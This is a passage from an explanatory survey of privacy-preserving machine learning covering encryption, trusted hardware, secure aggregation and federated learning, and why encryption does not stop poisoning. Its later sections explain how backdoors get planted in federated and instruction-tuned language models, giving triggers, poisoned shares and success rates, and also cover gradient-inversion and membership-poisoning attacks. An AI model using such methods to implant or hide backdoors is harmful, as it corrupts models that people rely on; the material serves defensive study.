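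Sav also co-wrote the most recent critique of POSEIDON, *HADES* (Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav, 2026), which calls the system impractical for federated learning because training takes hours to days. *HADES* encrypts only the most revealing features and trains a second, unencrypted network on the rest. Encrypting fewer features reduced the time per step by 7 to 28 percent in scaling tests. It also leaves room to pack several examples into one ciphertext, which saves more time. Training time on MNIST fell from 4.3 hours with 256 encrypted features to one hour with 64.

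The unencrypted gradients still leak information about the training images. Kaynak and colleagues attacked their own system by reconstructing images from these gradients, and measured the similarity to the originals on a scale where 1 means identical. The reconstructions scored 0.11 with 256 encrypted features, 0.26 with 64, and 0.48 with 16, so encrypting fewer features is faster but leaks more.

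POSEIDON's users, like a lone FHE server, can't watch the model as it trains. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, point out that this makes it hard to notice when a participant's bad data is harming the model. They suggest periodically decrypting a copy of the model, with noise added for differential privacy, while the encrypted original continues training undisturbed.

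### Functional encryption and what it reveals

With homomorphic encryption, the server computes a result it cannot read. Functional encryption gives the server a key for one particular function, which lets it compute that function's value in readable form but reveals nothing else about the data.

For example, a server with a key for the weights (2, 1, 3) can use an encryption of the record (4, 0, 5) to get the readable result 2 × 4 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 5 = 23. Many other records would also give 23. Once the server has the readable output of the first layer, it can compute the remaining layers at normal speed. *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (2019) is named for this kind of split between a first layer computed on encrypted data and later layers computed on unencrypted data.

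The server can combine enough of the revealed values to recover the record. With three different keys, it has three equations for the three numbers in the record, and can usually solve them. Training leaks much more than prediction because the weights change at every step, so the server needs new keys each time, and it can apply them to every record it has stored. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the first layer has 64 neurons, each set of keys gives the server 64 equations about every image, so 13 sufficiently different sets would let it recover all the images exactly. Designers would have to limit the number of keys, add noise, or accept the leak.

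Intermediate values can reveal the model as well as the data. Xie and colleagues showed this on earlier fine-tuning systems that hide the provider's LoRA matrices from the data owner but reveal some results at each step. The data owner could use the internal values for a single batch of 32 texts to build a copy that agreed with the provider's model on 99.2 percent of test inputs. With only the final scores, the data owner could still reach about 94 percent agreement by slipping extra sentences into the batch. The attack doesn't contradict the systems' security proofs, because those proofs allow the values to be revealed.

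Functional encryption also needs someone to issue the keys, and that party can read every record by creating a key for the function that returns the record itself. If the data owner issues the keys, it has to stay available throughout training to issue new ones. Functional encryption is therefore better suited to a fixed calculation, such as one score per patient, than to training.

### Trusted execution environments

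A trusted execution environment (TEE) does ordinary arithmetic on readable data inside a part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version that combines Intel's TDX with NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode. The processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine with keys that the operating system and the hypervisor never have, and it detects tampering with that memory. The protected area also includes the graphics cards, and the hardware encrypts all data sent between them and the processor.

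The hospital uses remote attestation to check that it is dealing with a genuine TEE running the right program. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The graphics cards supply their own signed report. The hospital checks the signatures, compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects, and only then sends the key that decrypts its scans. Attestation thus gives the hospital evidence that the server is running the agreed program, which honest-but-curious protocols do not provide.

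Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, timed training steps on eight NVIDIA B200 cards with the protection on and off.

| Model | Unprotected | Protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The arithmetic ran at almost full speed. The slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between the cards. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) had identified the same bottleneck, partly by emulation, in the previous generation of NVIDIA cards. All the B200 cards were in one machine. Training on a cluster would probably be slower, because the protected cards can't send data straight to the network and have to route it through the processor.

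Google uses TEEs in a system it calls confidential federated computations. Phones encrypt their data and upload it, and only approved programs running in a TEE can get the key. Outsiders can inspect these programs, and noise protects individual users in the results. One early use was to find common words missing from the dictionary of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. This task involves counting words, which is much simpler than training a network.

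The timings don't account for weaknesses in the hardware's security. In 2025, several research teams published physical and side-channel attacks on TEEs. A side-channel attack infers secrets from indirect clues, such as how long an operation takes or which parts of memory a program uses. In some of the physical attacks, the researchers placed an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory and recovered secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a genuine TEE. Chip makers replied that they don't promise protection against attacks that require physical access. A customer therefore has to trust both the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the server, who is often the party the customer wanted to keep out.

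### Which method suits which setting

The table sets the four methods beside FHE. The examples come from different hardware and tasks, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Whom the data owner must trust | Example of speed | Communication during training | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | Nobody, for secrecy | FELID: 16 texts in 651 s | None | Added weights and classifier of a 2-layer language model |
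| MPC | The computing parties, not to collude, and often a dealer | VeilTune: 32 short texts in 60 s | 26 GB per step in VeilTune | RoBERTa-large, 355 million weights |
| Multi-party homomorphic encryption | Nobody, for secrecy, if all follow the protocol | POSEIDON: small MNIST network in 1.4 hours | Ciphertexts from every party at every step | Small image networks |
| Functional encryption | Whoever issues the keys | No comparable run | New keys at every step | Small classifiers |
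| TEE | The chip maker and those with physical access | 10 to 13% slower than normal with 16-bit numbers | As in ordinary training, but encrypted | 43 billion weights (timed steps) |

MPC's speed advantage over FHE depends heavily on the network. On a fast local network, VeilTune is about 12 times as fast as FELID per token and per layer. When Xie and colleagues slowed the connection to 200 megabits per second with a 40-millisecond delay, a step took 664 seconds instead of 60, and the advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues cite MPC's need for a stable, fast connection throughout training as a reason to prefer FHE.

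FHE is also catching up with POSEIDON on small networks. In 2020, Sav and colleagues reported that POSEIDON, their system, was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than single-server encryption. It processed about 19 images per second with ten parties on older processors. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) reports ten passes over 4,800 MNIST images in 49 minutes, or about 16 images per second, on a graphics card and without help from the client.

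A TEE is the only practical choice today for anything the size of a modern language model. It suits a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and worries more about hackers or curious administrators than about someone tampering with the hardware. MPC is practical for small networks and LoRA matrices when two or three organisations have a fast connection and good reason not to collude, such as competing banks or a hospital and a regulator. A group of hospitals that can't let any data leave their premises could use multi-party homomorphic encryption for a small model if all of them can stay online. FHE makes most sense for an owner who wants to upload the data once, trusts nobody with it and can wait for days. Functional encryption isn't ready for training in any of these settings.

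## How federated learning hides the updates

In federated learning, each client trains on its own unencrypted data at normal speed, which avoids the slow arithmetic described in the previous sections. Only the update that the client sends to the server must still be hidden, because it can contain enough information to reconstruct the client's training examples, sometimes exactly.

### How a gradient gives away the input

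In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias, which training also adjusts:

z = w · x + b

Backpropagation works out c, the rate at which the loss rises as z rises. Raising a weight changes z in proportion to the input it multiplies, and raising the bias changes z directly, so

gradient for w = c · x

gradient for b = c

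The update contains both gradients, so the server can recover x by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. It doesn't need to know c or the right answer, or anything about the later layers.

Suppose a neuron in a clinic's model has weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and a bias of 1, and a patient's record is (2, 5). Then z = 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 1 = 3. If the right answer is 7 and the loss is the squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to z is c = 2 × (3 − 7) = −8. The clinic sends a weight gradient of (−16, −40) and a bias gradient of −8, and the server divides the first by the second to get the patient's record, (2, 5).

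When a batch contains several records, their gradients add up, and the division gives a mixture of the records. Suppose the clinic also trains on the record (4, 1), whose correct answer is 1.2. Then c for that record is 4, the total weight gradient is (0, −36), and the total bias gradient is −4. Dividing the first total by the second gives the server (0, 9), which matches neither patient. People who run federated systems have therefore often relied on large batches to hide individual examples.

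### Gradient inversion on realistic batches

Reconstructing training data from updates is called gradient inversion. Zhu and colleagues introduced it in 2019, according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025). Zhu's attack also works on layers where simple division fails. The server starts with a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the pixels until that gradient matches the client's. Zhu's public code attacked small, simple networks, and researchers have argued ever since about how well inversion works on larger models and batches.

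For networks that begin with a fully connected layer, large batches protect less than one might expect. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that relies on ReLU neurons, which have zero output and zero gradient for any example where z is negative. In a batch of 100 photographs, some neurons may be active for only one, and dividing such a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that photograph exactly. The server then computes the photograph's gradient on its copy of the model and subtracts it from the total. Some neurons that were active for two photographs now have only one left, so the server can divide again.

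With 1,000 neurons in the first layer, an honest-but-curious server recovered 94.7 percent of the photographs in batches of 128 from ImageNet, a large image collection. It recovered only 17.5 percent at a batch size of 256, and less than 2 percent on MNIST even at 128. A malicious server that adjusted the biases before sending out the model recovered 98 percent of ImageNet photographs in batches of 300. Unusual photographs are the easiest to recover because they activate neurons that few others do. In a hospital's data, these could be the images of patients with rare conditions.

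These experiments used a two-layer network with random starting weights, and each client sent a single gradient instead of training locally for several steps. Training for several steps doesn't necessarily protect the client, though. According to its abstract, *SPEAR++* (2025), a related attack, also works on updates from federated averaging.

Text is easier to test than images because a language model has a fixed vocabulary. In a linear layer, every column of the weight gradient is a combination of the vectors that represent the batch's tokens. The DAGER attack therefore checks which tokens in the vocabulary could be part of such a combination. It becomes slow and unreliable when a batch contains many long texts. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) first narrows down the likely tokens, then builds candidate sentences and looks for the small set whose gradients add up to the observed gradient.

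Li and Li tested this on GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion weights, using batches of 16 film reviews. Their reconstructions scored 76.4 out of 100 on a measure of how much of the original word sequence is preserved, compared with 31.6 for DAGER. They still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, and from clients that had trained for several local steps.

LoRA updates reveal less because they contain far fewer numbers. DAGER works on them only if the batch has no more tokens than the LoRA matrices have columns, a number usually between 1 and 64. However, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) showed in *MineGrad* that a malicious server can get around this limit by sending clients a rigged pretrained model. Each column of a LoRA matrix then reveals a different token, and the server collects more tokens from the matrices in other layers. For image models, *Breaking the Privacy Promise*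 (2026) reports clearly better reconstructions from LoRA updates at batch sizes of 1 and 4, but much smaller gains at 16 and 32.

The best evidence that the danger is limited comes from Valadi and colleagues, most of whom work for Scaleout Systems, which makes federated-learning software. They attacked five modern image models with one photograph per batch and gave the attacker the correct label. Only Swin-T yielded a recognisable picture. Small design choices mattered a great deal. In ResNet18, a standard image network, the order of operations inside each block determined whether the attack worked. The team concludes that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned models. The study excludes malicious servers, attacks based on division, and attackers who already know what the client's images tend to look like, so it doesn't contradict the other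 results. It also doesn't cover text.

So a client can't judge from the batch size alone how much its update reveals. This uncertainty has practical consequences. When two Swedish healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure, the national data protection authority concluded that the local weights might expose patient information, and the project received no extension. Valadi and colleagues say that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that organisations assess the risks properly.

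### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so the clients can hide the individual ones. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol for doing this with phones.

Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 have the updates 4, 7 and −2. Each pair agrees on a random number called a mask, which is 50 for clients 1 and 2, −20 for clients 1 and 3, and 35 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

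| Client | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | + 50 − 20 | 34 |
| 2 | 7 | − 50 + 35 | −8 |
| 3 | −2 | + 20 − 35 | −17 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server gets the correct sum. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a fixed number and draw the masks from the whole range, which makes each masked update look random.

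An update with a million weights needs a million masks per pair of clients, and sending them all would take far too much traffic. Each pair therefore agrees on one short random seed and generates the masks from it. To agree on a seed, each client publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key. Client 1 combines its secret key with client 2's public key, client 2 does the reverse, and both get the same seed. The server passes the public keys along but can't work out the seed from them.

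### Clients that drop out

Phones often lose their connection in the middle of a round. If client 3 disappears before sending its −17, the server has 34 − 8 = 26. The correct sum of the other two updates is 11, and the extra 15 comes from the masks those two clients share with client 3, −20 + 35. The server needs client 3's secret key to remove them.

Clients prepare for dropouts by splitting their secret keys into shares at the start of the round. In Shamir's method, a client hides its secret as the height of a line at position 0 and chooses the slope at random. For a secret of 6 and a slope of 5, the shares are the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 16 and 21. Any two shares determine the line and recover the 6, but one share alone is compatible with every possible secret. Real systems do this modulo a large prime and use more complicated curves when recovery should take more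 than two shares. *LightSecAgg* (2021) uses the same two-out-of-three arrangement to explain the protocol. If client 3 drops out, clients 1 and 2 give the server their shares of client 3's key, and the server computes the leftover masks and subtracts them.

This creates a new problem when client 3 is merely slow. The server treats it as having dropped out and reconstructs its masks, which add up to 20 − 35 = −15. If client 3's message, −17, then arrives, the server can subtract −15 from it to get the private update, −2.

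To prevent this, each client adds another mask generated from a private seed, which it also splits into shares. If client 3's private mask is 60, it sends 43 instead of −17. Removing the pairwise masks leaves 58, from which the server learns nothing about the update unless it knows the 60. For each client, the server must request either shares of the secret key, if the client dropped out, or shares of the private seed, if its update arrived. Honest clients never hand over both for the same client.

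A malicious server could still tell some clients that client 3 had dropped out and others that it hadn't, and so collect both kinds of share from them. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore offer a second version with an extra round, in which the clients sign the list of those who remain and check each other's signatures. This version also requires a registry of client identities, which stops the server from inventing clients.

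The protocol adds little traffic. With 16-bit numbers, 1,024 clients and about a million weights, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from making every masked number long enough to hold the sum, since the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can take up to 26 bits. With 16,384 clients and almost 17 million weights, each client sends 1.98 times as much data.

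Computation is more of a problem, because every client has to generate masks for every other client. A round with 1,000 clients has almost half a million pairs. In tests with 10, 40 and 70 clients, *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) found that the overhead of the basic protocol rose substantially with the number of clients. Later protocols scale better. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* describes one in which each client's work grows much more slowly than the number of clients.

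### Homomorphic encryption and the decryption key

Clients can also encrypt their updates homomorphically, for example with CKKS, and let the server add the ciphertexts. Some systems use Paillier, an older scheme that can add encrypted numbers but can't multiply them together.

The server must not have the decryption key, so the simplest solution is to give the same key to every client. The server adds the ciphertexts and returns the encrypted sum, which the clients decrypt. Yıldırım and colleagues point out that a single client can pass the key to the server, which can then decrypt everyone's updates. A hacker who breaks into one client could do the same, so secrecy depends on every client protecting the key, even in a federation with a thousand members.

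Splitting the key among the clients, as the three clinics did in the previous section, solves this problem. The xMK-CKKS scheme splits the key this way, but it needs every client's help to decrypt each sum. A threshold key needs only some of the clients, for example any 700 out of 1,000. Decryption then still works if 300 clients drop out, but 700 clients who collude with the server can decrypt individual updates. The clients also need a way to check that they are decrypting a sum, because a malicious server could send them a single client's update instead.

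Two servers can do without encryption if each receives only part of every update, but here too one dishonest client can cause a lot of damage. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) reports such a flaw in an earlier system, LSFL. Each client sends server A its update plus random noise, and sends server B its update minus the same noise. If three clients have updates of 4, 7 and −2 and noise of 10, −3 and 6, server A receives 14, 4 and 4, and server B receives −6, 10 and −8. The average update is 3. To help detect outliers, server B halves each of its numbers, subtracts the average, and sends the results, −6, 2 and −7, to server A.

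Server A can't interpret these results until client 1 reveals that it sent −6 to server B. Half of that is −3, and −3 − (−6) = 3, which gives server A the average. For client 2, server A computes 2 × (2 + 3) = 10, the number server B received. Averaging 10 with its own 4 gives 7, client 2's private update. The same calculation gives −2 for client 3. Herath's team redesigned the system to prevent this. They report that their version has an overhead of 56 milliseconds and about 1.1 megabytes of traffic per round. It still assumes that both servers follow the protocol.

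### Why encrypting updates is affordable

Each client scales its own update before encrypting it, so the server only has to add the encrypted updates together. This addition has a multiplicative depth of zero and needs no bootstrapping, rotations or polynomial approximations. At the speeds given earlier for PhantomFHE, adding one client's two million encrypted weights to a running total takes about two milliseconds, whereas a training step in FELID takes minutes.

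Ciphertext size is a greater burden, especially for phones, though the ciphertexts are smaller than in encrypted training because the modulus can be much shorter. *SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) uses a ring degree of 8,192 for a network that recognises distracted drivers. With its parameters, a CKKS ciphertext takes up roughly 290 kilobytes and holds 4,096 numbers, or about 70 bytes per number. Encrypting all 2.2 million of the network's weights would therefore increase an update from 9 megabytes to about 150, whereas secure aggregation would less than double it.

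Gül and colleagues avoid most of this by encrypting only the largest components of each update. Their clients already add random noise for differential privacy, and they send any component smaller than the typical noise unencrypted, on the grounds that the noise hides it. In a simulation with six clients on one computer, encryption made training only 8 to 10 percent slower than the same training with noise alone.

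That figure may be a poor guide to encrypting a whole update. In the algorithm as printed, the client multiplies the update by the learning rate before comparing it with the threshold, so with a small learning rate few components, if any, would be large enough to be encrypted. Each client can also decrypt the combined update on its own, which brings back the danger that one of them helps the server. Leaving part of an update unencrypted is risky too, as Kaynak and colleagues showed by attacking their own system.

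### What stays exposed

The server usually sees the sum of the updates, and the sum can leak information too. If 128 clients each send the gradient for one photograph, the total is the same as the gradient for a single batch of 128 photographs. An attack that works on such a batch also works on the sum, although the server can't tell which client a recovered photograph came from. Recovering photographs is much harder in a round with thousands of clients. The clients also learn from the sum. In the three-client example, client 1 can subtract its own update, 4, from the total, 9, to find that the other two add up to 5.

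The finished model is also exposed once someone decrypts it, so it still needs differential privacy, which works better when encryption has protected the training. Yıldırım and colleagues compared two ways of adding noise on a dataset of handwritten characters. When clients trained without encryption and added noise to every update, the model's test loss was 2.37. When they trained under encryption and the noise went only into released copies, it was 1.09. The estimated privacy loss was also lower, at 4.3 instead of 7.3. These privacy estimates come from simulated attacks, so they don't guarantee that a stronger attack would fail.

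None of these methods protects the training examples on the client's own machine, where they have to be readable for training. An attacker who breaks into the phone or the hospital's server can read them. Hiding the updates also makes a bad update harder to notice.

### What deployed systems use

Google used secure aggregation on a large scale for years. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), it protected the training of language models for Gboard and of the Android feature that suggests which text to select. An improved version of the protocol could handle models with millions of weights and thousands of clients per round.

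Google has since moved Gboard training to the TEE-based system described in the previous section. Phones now upload encrypted training examples instead of computing gradients (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). The old system combined secure aggregation, and later a successor called Willow, with noise for differential privacy.

Daly and colleagues at Google give several reasons for the change. Training on phones limited the size of the models, and each round had to wait until enough phones were available. The old system also restricted how often a phone could contribute, for example to once every 144 hours, and outsiders could not check what ran on Google's servers. Now that all the data is available before training starts, the server can spread out each phone's contributions in the way that gives the most privacy for a given amount of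 noise. The team reports faster training, better accuracy and stronger privacy guarantees.

The disadvantage is that users now have to trust the hardware. Meta's system, Papaya, is a compromise between the two designs. Phones still compute their own updates, and a TEE on the server adds them up. Apple has used federated learning for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard. Banks have also built federated systems to detect fraud, and hospitals have built them to learn from medical records.

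Google's new system doesn't fit the original description of federated learning, in which the data never leaves the device. Daly's team proposed a broader definition in 2024, based on whether clients control who may use their data and for what. Users who read that a keyboard uses federated learning therefore can't assume that their typing stays on the phone, because a server may have an encrypted copy.

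## Why encryption does not stop poisoning

A client can encrypt a corrupted update just as easily as an honest one, and the server will then add both to the model. The argument that encryption cannot prevent this has four premises:

1. Encryption controls who can read a value.
2. Poisoning lies in what the value is.
3. A participant chooses its data and its update before encrypting them.
4. A correct scheme carries a bad value as faithfully as a good one.

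Each premise needs some qualification, but the conclusion survives.

### Testing the premises

Authenticated encryption, which TLS uses, hides a value and attaches a short tag that only someone with the key can compute, so the recipient notices if anyone else has altered the ciphertext. The tag proves that the value is the one the sender encrypted, but not that the sender was honest. Homomorphic encryption doesn't provide even this proof on its own, because the server has to be able to change ciphertexts to calculate with them.

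A server that could read every update would still sometimes miss attackers or suspect honest participants. A strange update may come from a hospital with unusual patients or a badly calibrated scanner. NIST's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post written with the UK government, warns that a malicious participant often looks no different from an honest one with poor data. Attackers can also send updates that stay within the normal range of honest ones and still damage the model, as Shome and Eiers (2026) describe in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*. Encryption makes detection harder because it hides the updates' values, so the server can't use them as evidence.

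Participants control what they encrypt, and the server sees neither their data nor their training. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) identifies this lack of visibility as the weak point of federated learning. Special hardware can limit participants' control. Google's newer system trains in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so a phone can't submit an invented update, but it can still upload invented examples. Sometimes an honest client collects data that somebody else has already poisoned, and encrypting that data doesn't undo the poisoning.

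An encryption scheme is correct if the decrypted result matches the same arithmetic on plaintexts, so a correct scheme also preserves the effect of bad values. Nicoletti and colleagues found that their encrypted runs produced exactly the same weights as unencrypted ones, so poisoned examples would have had the same effect with or without encryption. CKKS introduces errors, but they are far too small to cancel out an attack.

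Even MPC protocols with security against malicious parties, which force everyone to follow the protocol, don't stop poisoning. Cryptographers define this kind of security by imagining a trusted party who collects all the inputs, does the calculation and returns the result. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the trusted party. An attacker who gives the trusted party poisoned data gets a poisoned model back, so a secure protocol can produce one too. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) points out that the usual definition doesn't account for data owners with poisoned data.

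### Nine honest clients and one attacker

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single weight, and nine of them send an update of 0.1. If the tenth did the same, the average would be 0.1. To make the average 1.0 instead, the tenth client needs the updates to sum to 10. It expects the others to send 0.9 in total, so it sends 10 − 0.9 = 9.1.

With secure aggregation, the server learns only that the sum is 10. Ten honest clients sending 1.0 each would produce the same sum, as would five clients sending 2 and five sending 0. If earlier sums were all close to 1, a sum of 10 might suggest that something is wrong, but the server can't tell which client raised it and so can't remove that client's contribution. A server that could read the individual updates would detect that one was 91 times as large as the others.

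The attacker doesn't need to know the other updates precisely. If the nine honest clients had sent 0.2 each, the average would have been 1.09, still close to the target.

### Which protections help against which threats

In the table, "encryption in use" means homomorphic encryption, MPC or a TEE. A dishonest contributor is a participant who wants to harm the model. A compromised client belongs to an honest participant, but an intruder controls it.

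| Threat | Encryption at rest | Encryption in transit | Encryption in use | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data | Protects stolen disks | Protects data on the network | Protects data from the computing party | Hides single updates from the server |
| Tampering by an outsider | Detects it if authenticated | Detects it (TLS) | Depends on the method | Relies on a secure connection |
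| Dishonest contributor | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection, and hides who did it |
| Poisoned source data | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection, and hides where it came from |
| Compromised client | No protection while the client is running | No protection | No protection | No protection, and hides which client it is |

An intruder who compromises a client can use its keys, so the corrupted update arrives correctly encrypted and, if the system uses signatures, correctly signed.

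In *PRoVEFL*, Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) treat privacy, robustness against malicious clients and proof of correct aggregation as three separate properties. They note that hiding updates can make malicious updates harder to identify. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) add that designers can't simply combine the existing solutions. Many defences against bad updates compare and sort them, and those operations are slow on hidden values.

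### Backdoors in federated learning

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced model poisoning in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and showed how much one client could do with it. Their attacker controls a client's data, its training procedure and the weights it submits, and can change tactics from round to round. The client trains a model that does the normal task well but also contains a backdoor. It then enlarges its update so that the backdoor survives the averaging, as the tenth client did with its 9.1.

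The backdoor could respond to ordinary features of a picture, so no one had to alter the picture to trigger it. For example, an image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird. In the tests, one attacker taking part in a single round was enough to make the backdoor work every time.

The team also trained a next-word prediction model with 80,000 participants. Eight attackers, or 0.01 percent of the participants, made the backdoor work half the time. When attackers could only poison their training data, it took 400 of them to get the same result, because averaging with so many honest updates diluted theirs.

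Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that secure aggregation makes the attack easier, because the server can neither spot an abnormal update nor trace it to a client. They also showed that a server that can read the updates may still miss the attack. An attacker who knows roughly what the server looks for can train the model to evade detection, and the researchers' backdoored models passed even fairly sophisticated checks.

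Vassilev and colleagues report in their NIST taxonomy (2025) that most of these backdoors fade unless the compromised clients keep taking part, although some variants last longer. Attacks that try to ruin the whole model usually need a large share of the clients, and the drop in accuracy reveals them. A backdoor needs fewer clients and barely affects accuracy.

The likely share of malicious clients depends on the kind of federation. Shome and Eiers tested their defence with 9 malicious clients out of 25, or 36 percent. That might happen in a small group of organisations, but with a keyboard used on a million phones, an attacker would have to compromise 360,000 of them. Eight participants in 80,000 is a far more realistic threat to such a keyboard. In a federation of ten hospitals, a single break-in gives the attacker 10 percent of the clients.

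None of the real-world poisoning cases in NIST's taxonomy involved federated learning. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. These attackers used the same channels as everyone else, so encrypting those channels would have protected their messages too.

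### Federated language models

Recent experiments on language models suggest that a federation can train a backdoored model even if all its members are honest. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) assumes that the attacker only publishes poisoned text online or contributes it to a crowd-sourced dataset. Clients then collect the text without noticing that it is poisoned.

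The experiments used two language models with seven billion weights each, Vicuna and Llama 2, fine-tuned to answer trivia questions. Ten clients trained LoRA matrices over 100 rounds. The trigger was either a few meaningless letters or an ordinary word such as "Firstly". The last column of the table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer to questions containing the trigger. The third column assumes that all clients have datasets of the same size.

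| Clients with poisoned data | Poisoned share of their data | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 93% to nearly 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |

Accuracy on normal questions hardly changed. The poison also seems to work better when spread evenly, since 2 percent across all ten clients did at least about as well as 4 percent concentrated in four. Zhao and colleagues explain that the affected clients all push the weights in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel the backdoor.

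This common push is strongest early in training. Once the model has learned the backdoor, examples with the trigger produce almost no loss and therefore almost no gradient, so the updates from affected clients look like those from other clients. A server that starts checking late may find nothing unusual, even though the model already contains the backdoor.

The paper's abstract calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat, a stronger claim than its results support. Two of the three defences tested kept attack success close to zero as long as most clients had clean data. They failed when most clients were affected, as would happen if everyone used the same contaminated dataset. Both defences also analyse individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

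Honest clients could clean their data before training. *ProtegoFed* (2026) proposes such a defence, but warns that a client's own data may not contain enough information to find the poison. There is still little evidence, and *FedGraph* (2026) describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored. A test with ten clients and a model of seven billion weights is also much smaller than a large deployment.

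### Poisoned data in multi-party computation

The servers in MPC training can't look for suspicious examples in the ordinary way, because they hold only random-looking shares of the data. Chaudhari and colleagues attacked models trained under four MPC frameworks, using five datasets. A backdoor attack worked every time when the attacker controlled one of 20 data owners. A second attack, which changes the model's answer for a few chosen records, succeeded more than 83 percent of the time. Ordinary accuracy measurements didn't reveal either attack, and the servers had carried out the training correctly in every case.

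In one defence, each owner trains a model on its own data and splits that model into shares. Under MPC, the servers discard models that do badly on a combined set of test examples and let the rest vote on each prediction. A dishonest owner can submit any model but gets only one vote. The defence held up in tests with as many as 9 dishonest owners out of 20.

This is also much faster, because the training happens on unencrypted data. For one neural network, it was 39 times faster than training under a four-party MPC framework. But each model learns from only one owner's data, so an owner with few records may contribute little. Chaudhari and colleagues report that accuracy remained high in most of their tests, including many where the owners had different kinds of data.

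### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

Poisoning can also expose data that encryption was supposed to keep secret. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that someone who adds a few examples to the training data can make the finished model reveal more about other people's data.

One of their attacks reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can be sensitive, for example if all the records come from patients with the same disease. The attack is easiest to see in a simple classifier that labels each record by majority vote among the three most similar training records. The attacker already knows a person's record and adds three examples to the training data: an exact copy with the right label, an exact copy with a wrong label, and a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label.

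If the original record is in the data, the three closest matches are the original and the two exact copies. Two of the three have the right label, so the classifier predicts correctly. If the original is missing, the altered copy takes its place and the classifier predicts the wrong label. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart with a single query.

The same principle works well on neural networks, though the test isn't perfect. Tramèr and colleagues added eight poisoned examples to CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in several earlier experiments. They could then identify 59 percent of the targeted images that were in the training data, compared with 7 percent without poisoning. In both cases, they wrongly flagged one in a thousand images that weren't in it. They also hid a six-digit number in the training text of a language model. With 64 poisoned sentences added to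 the text, an attacker needed a median of 230 guesses to find the number, instead of 9,018.

An attacker can poison the training data while following an MPC protocol exactly, since it only has to choose its own data and query the finished model. Tramèr and colleagues therefore doubt that cryptographic privacy guarantees mean much when the parties can choose their training data freely. The guarantees still cover everything that happens during the computation, so the leak comes from the finished model. Differential privacy helps because its guarantee holds for every dataset, including a poisoned one, but it usually lowers accuracy.

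### How much poison a large model needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make large models hard to poison, since even 0.1 percent of a huge dataset is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

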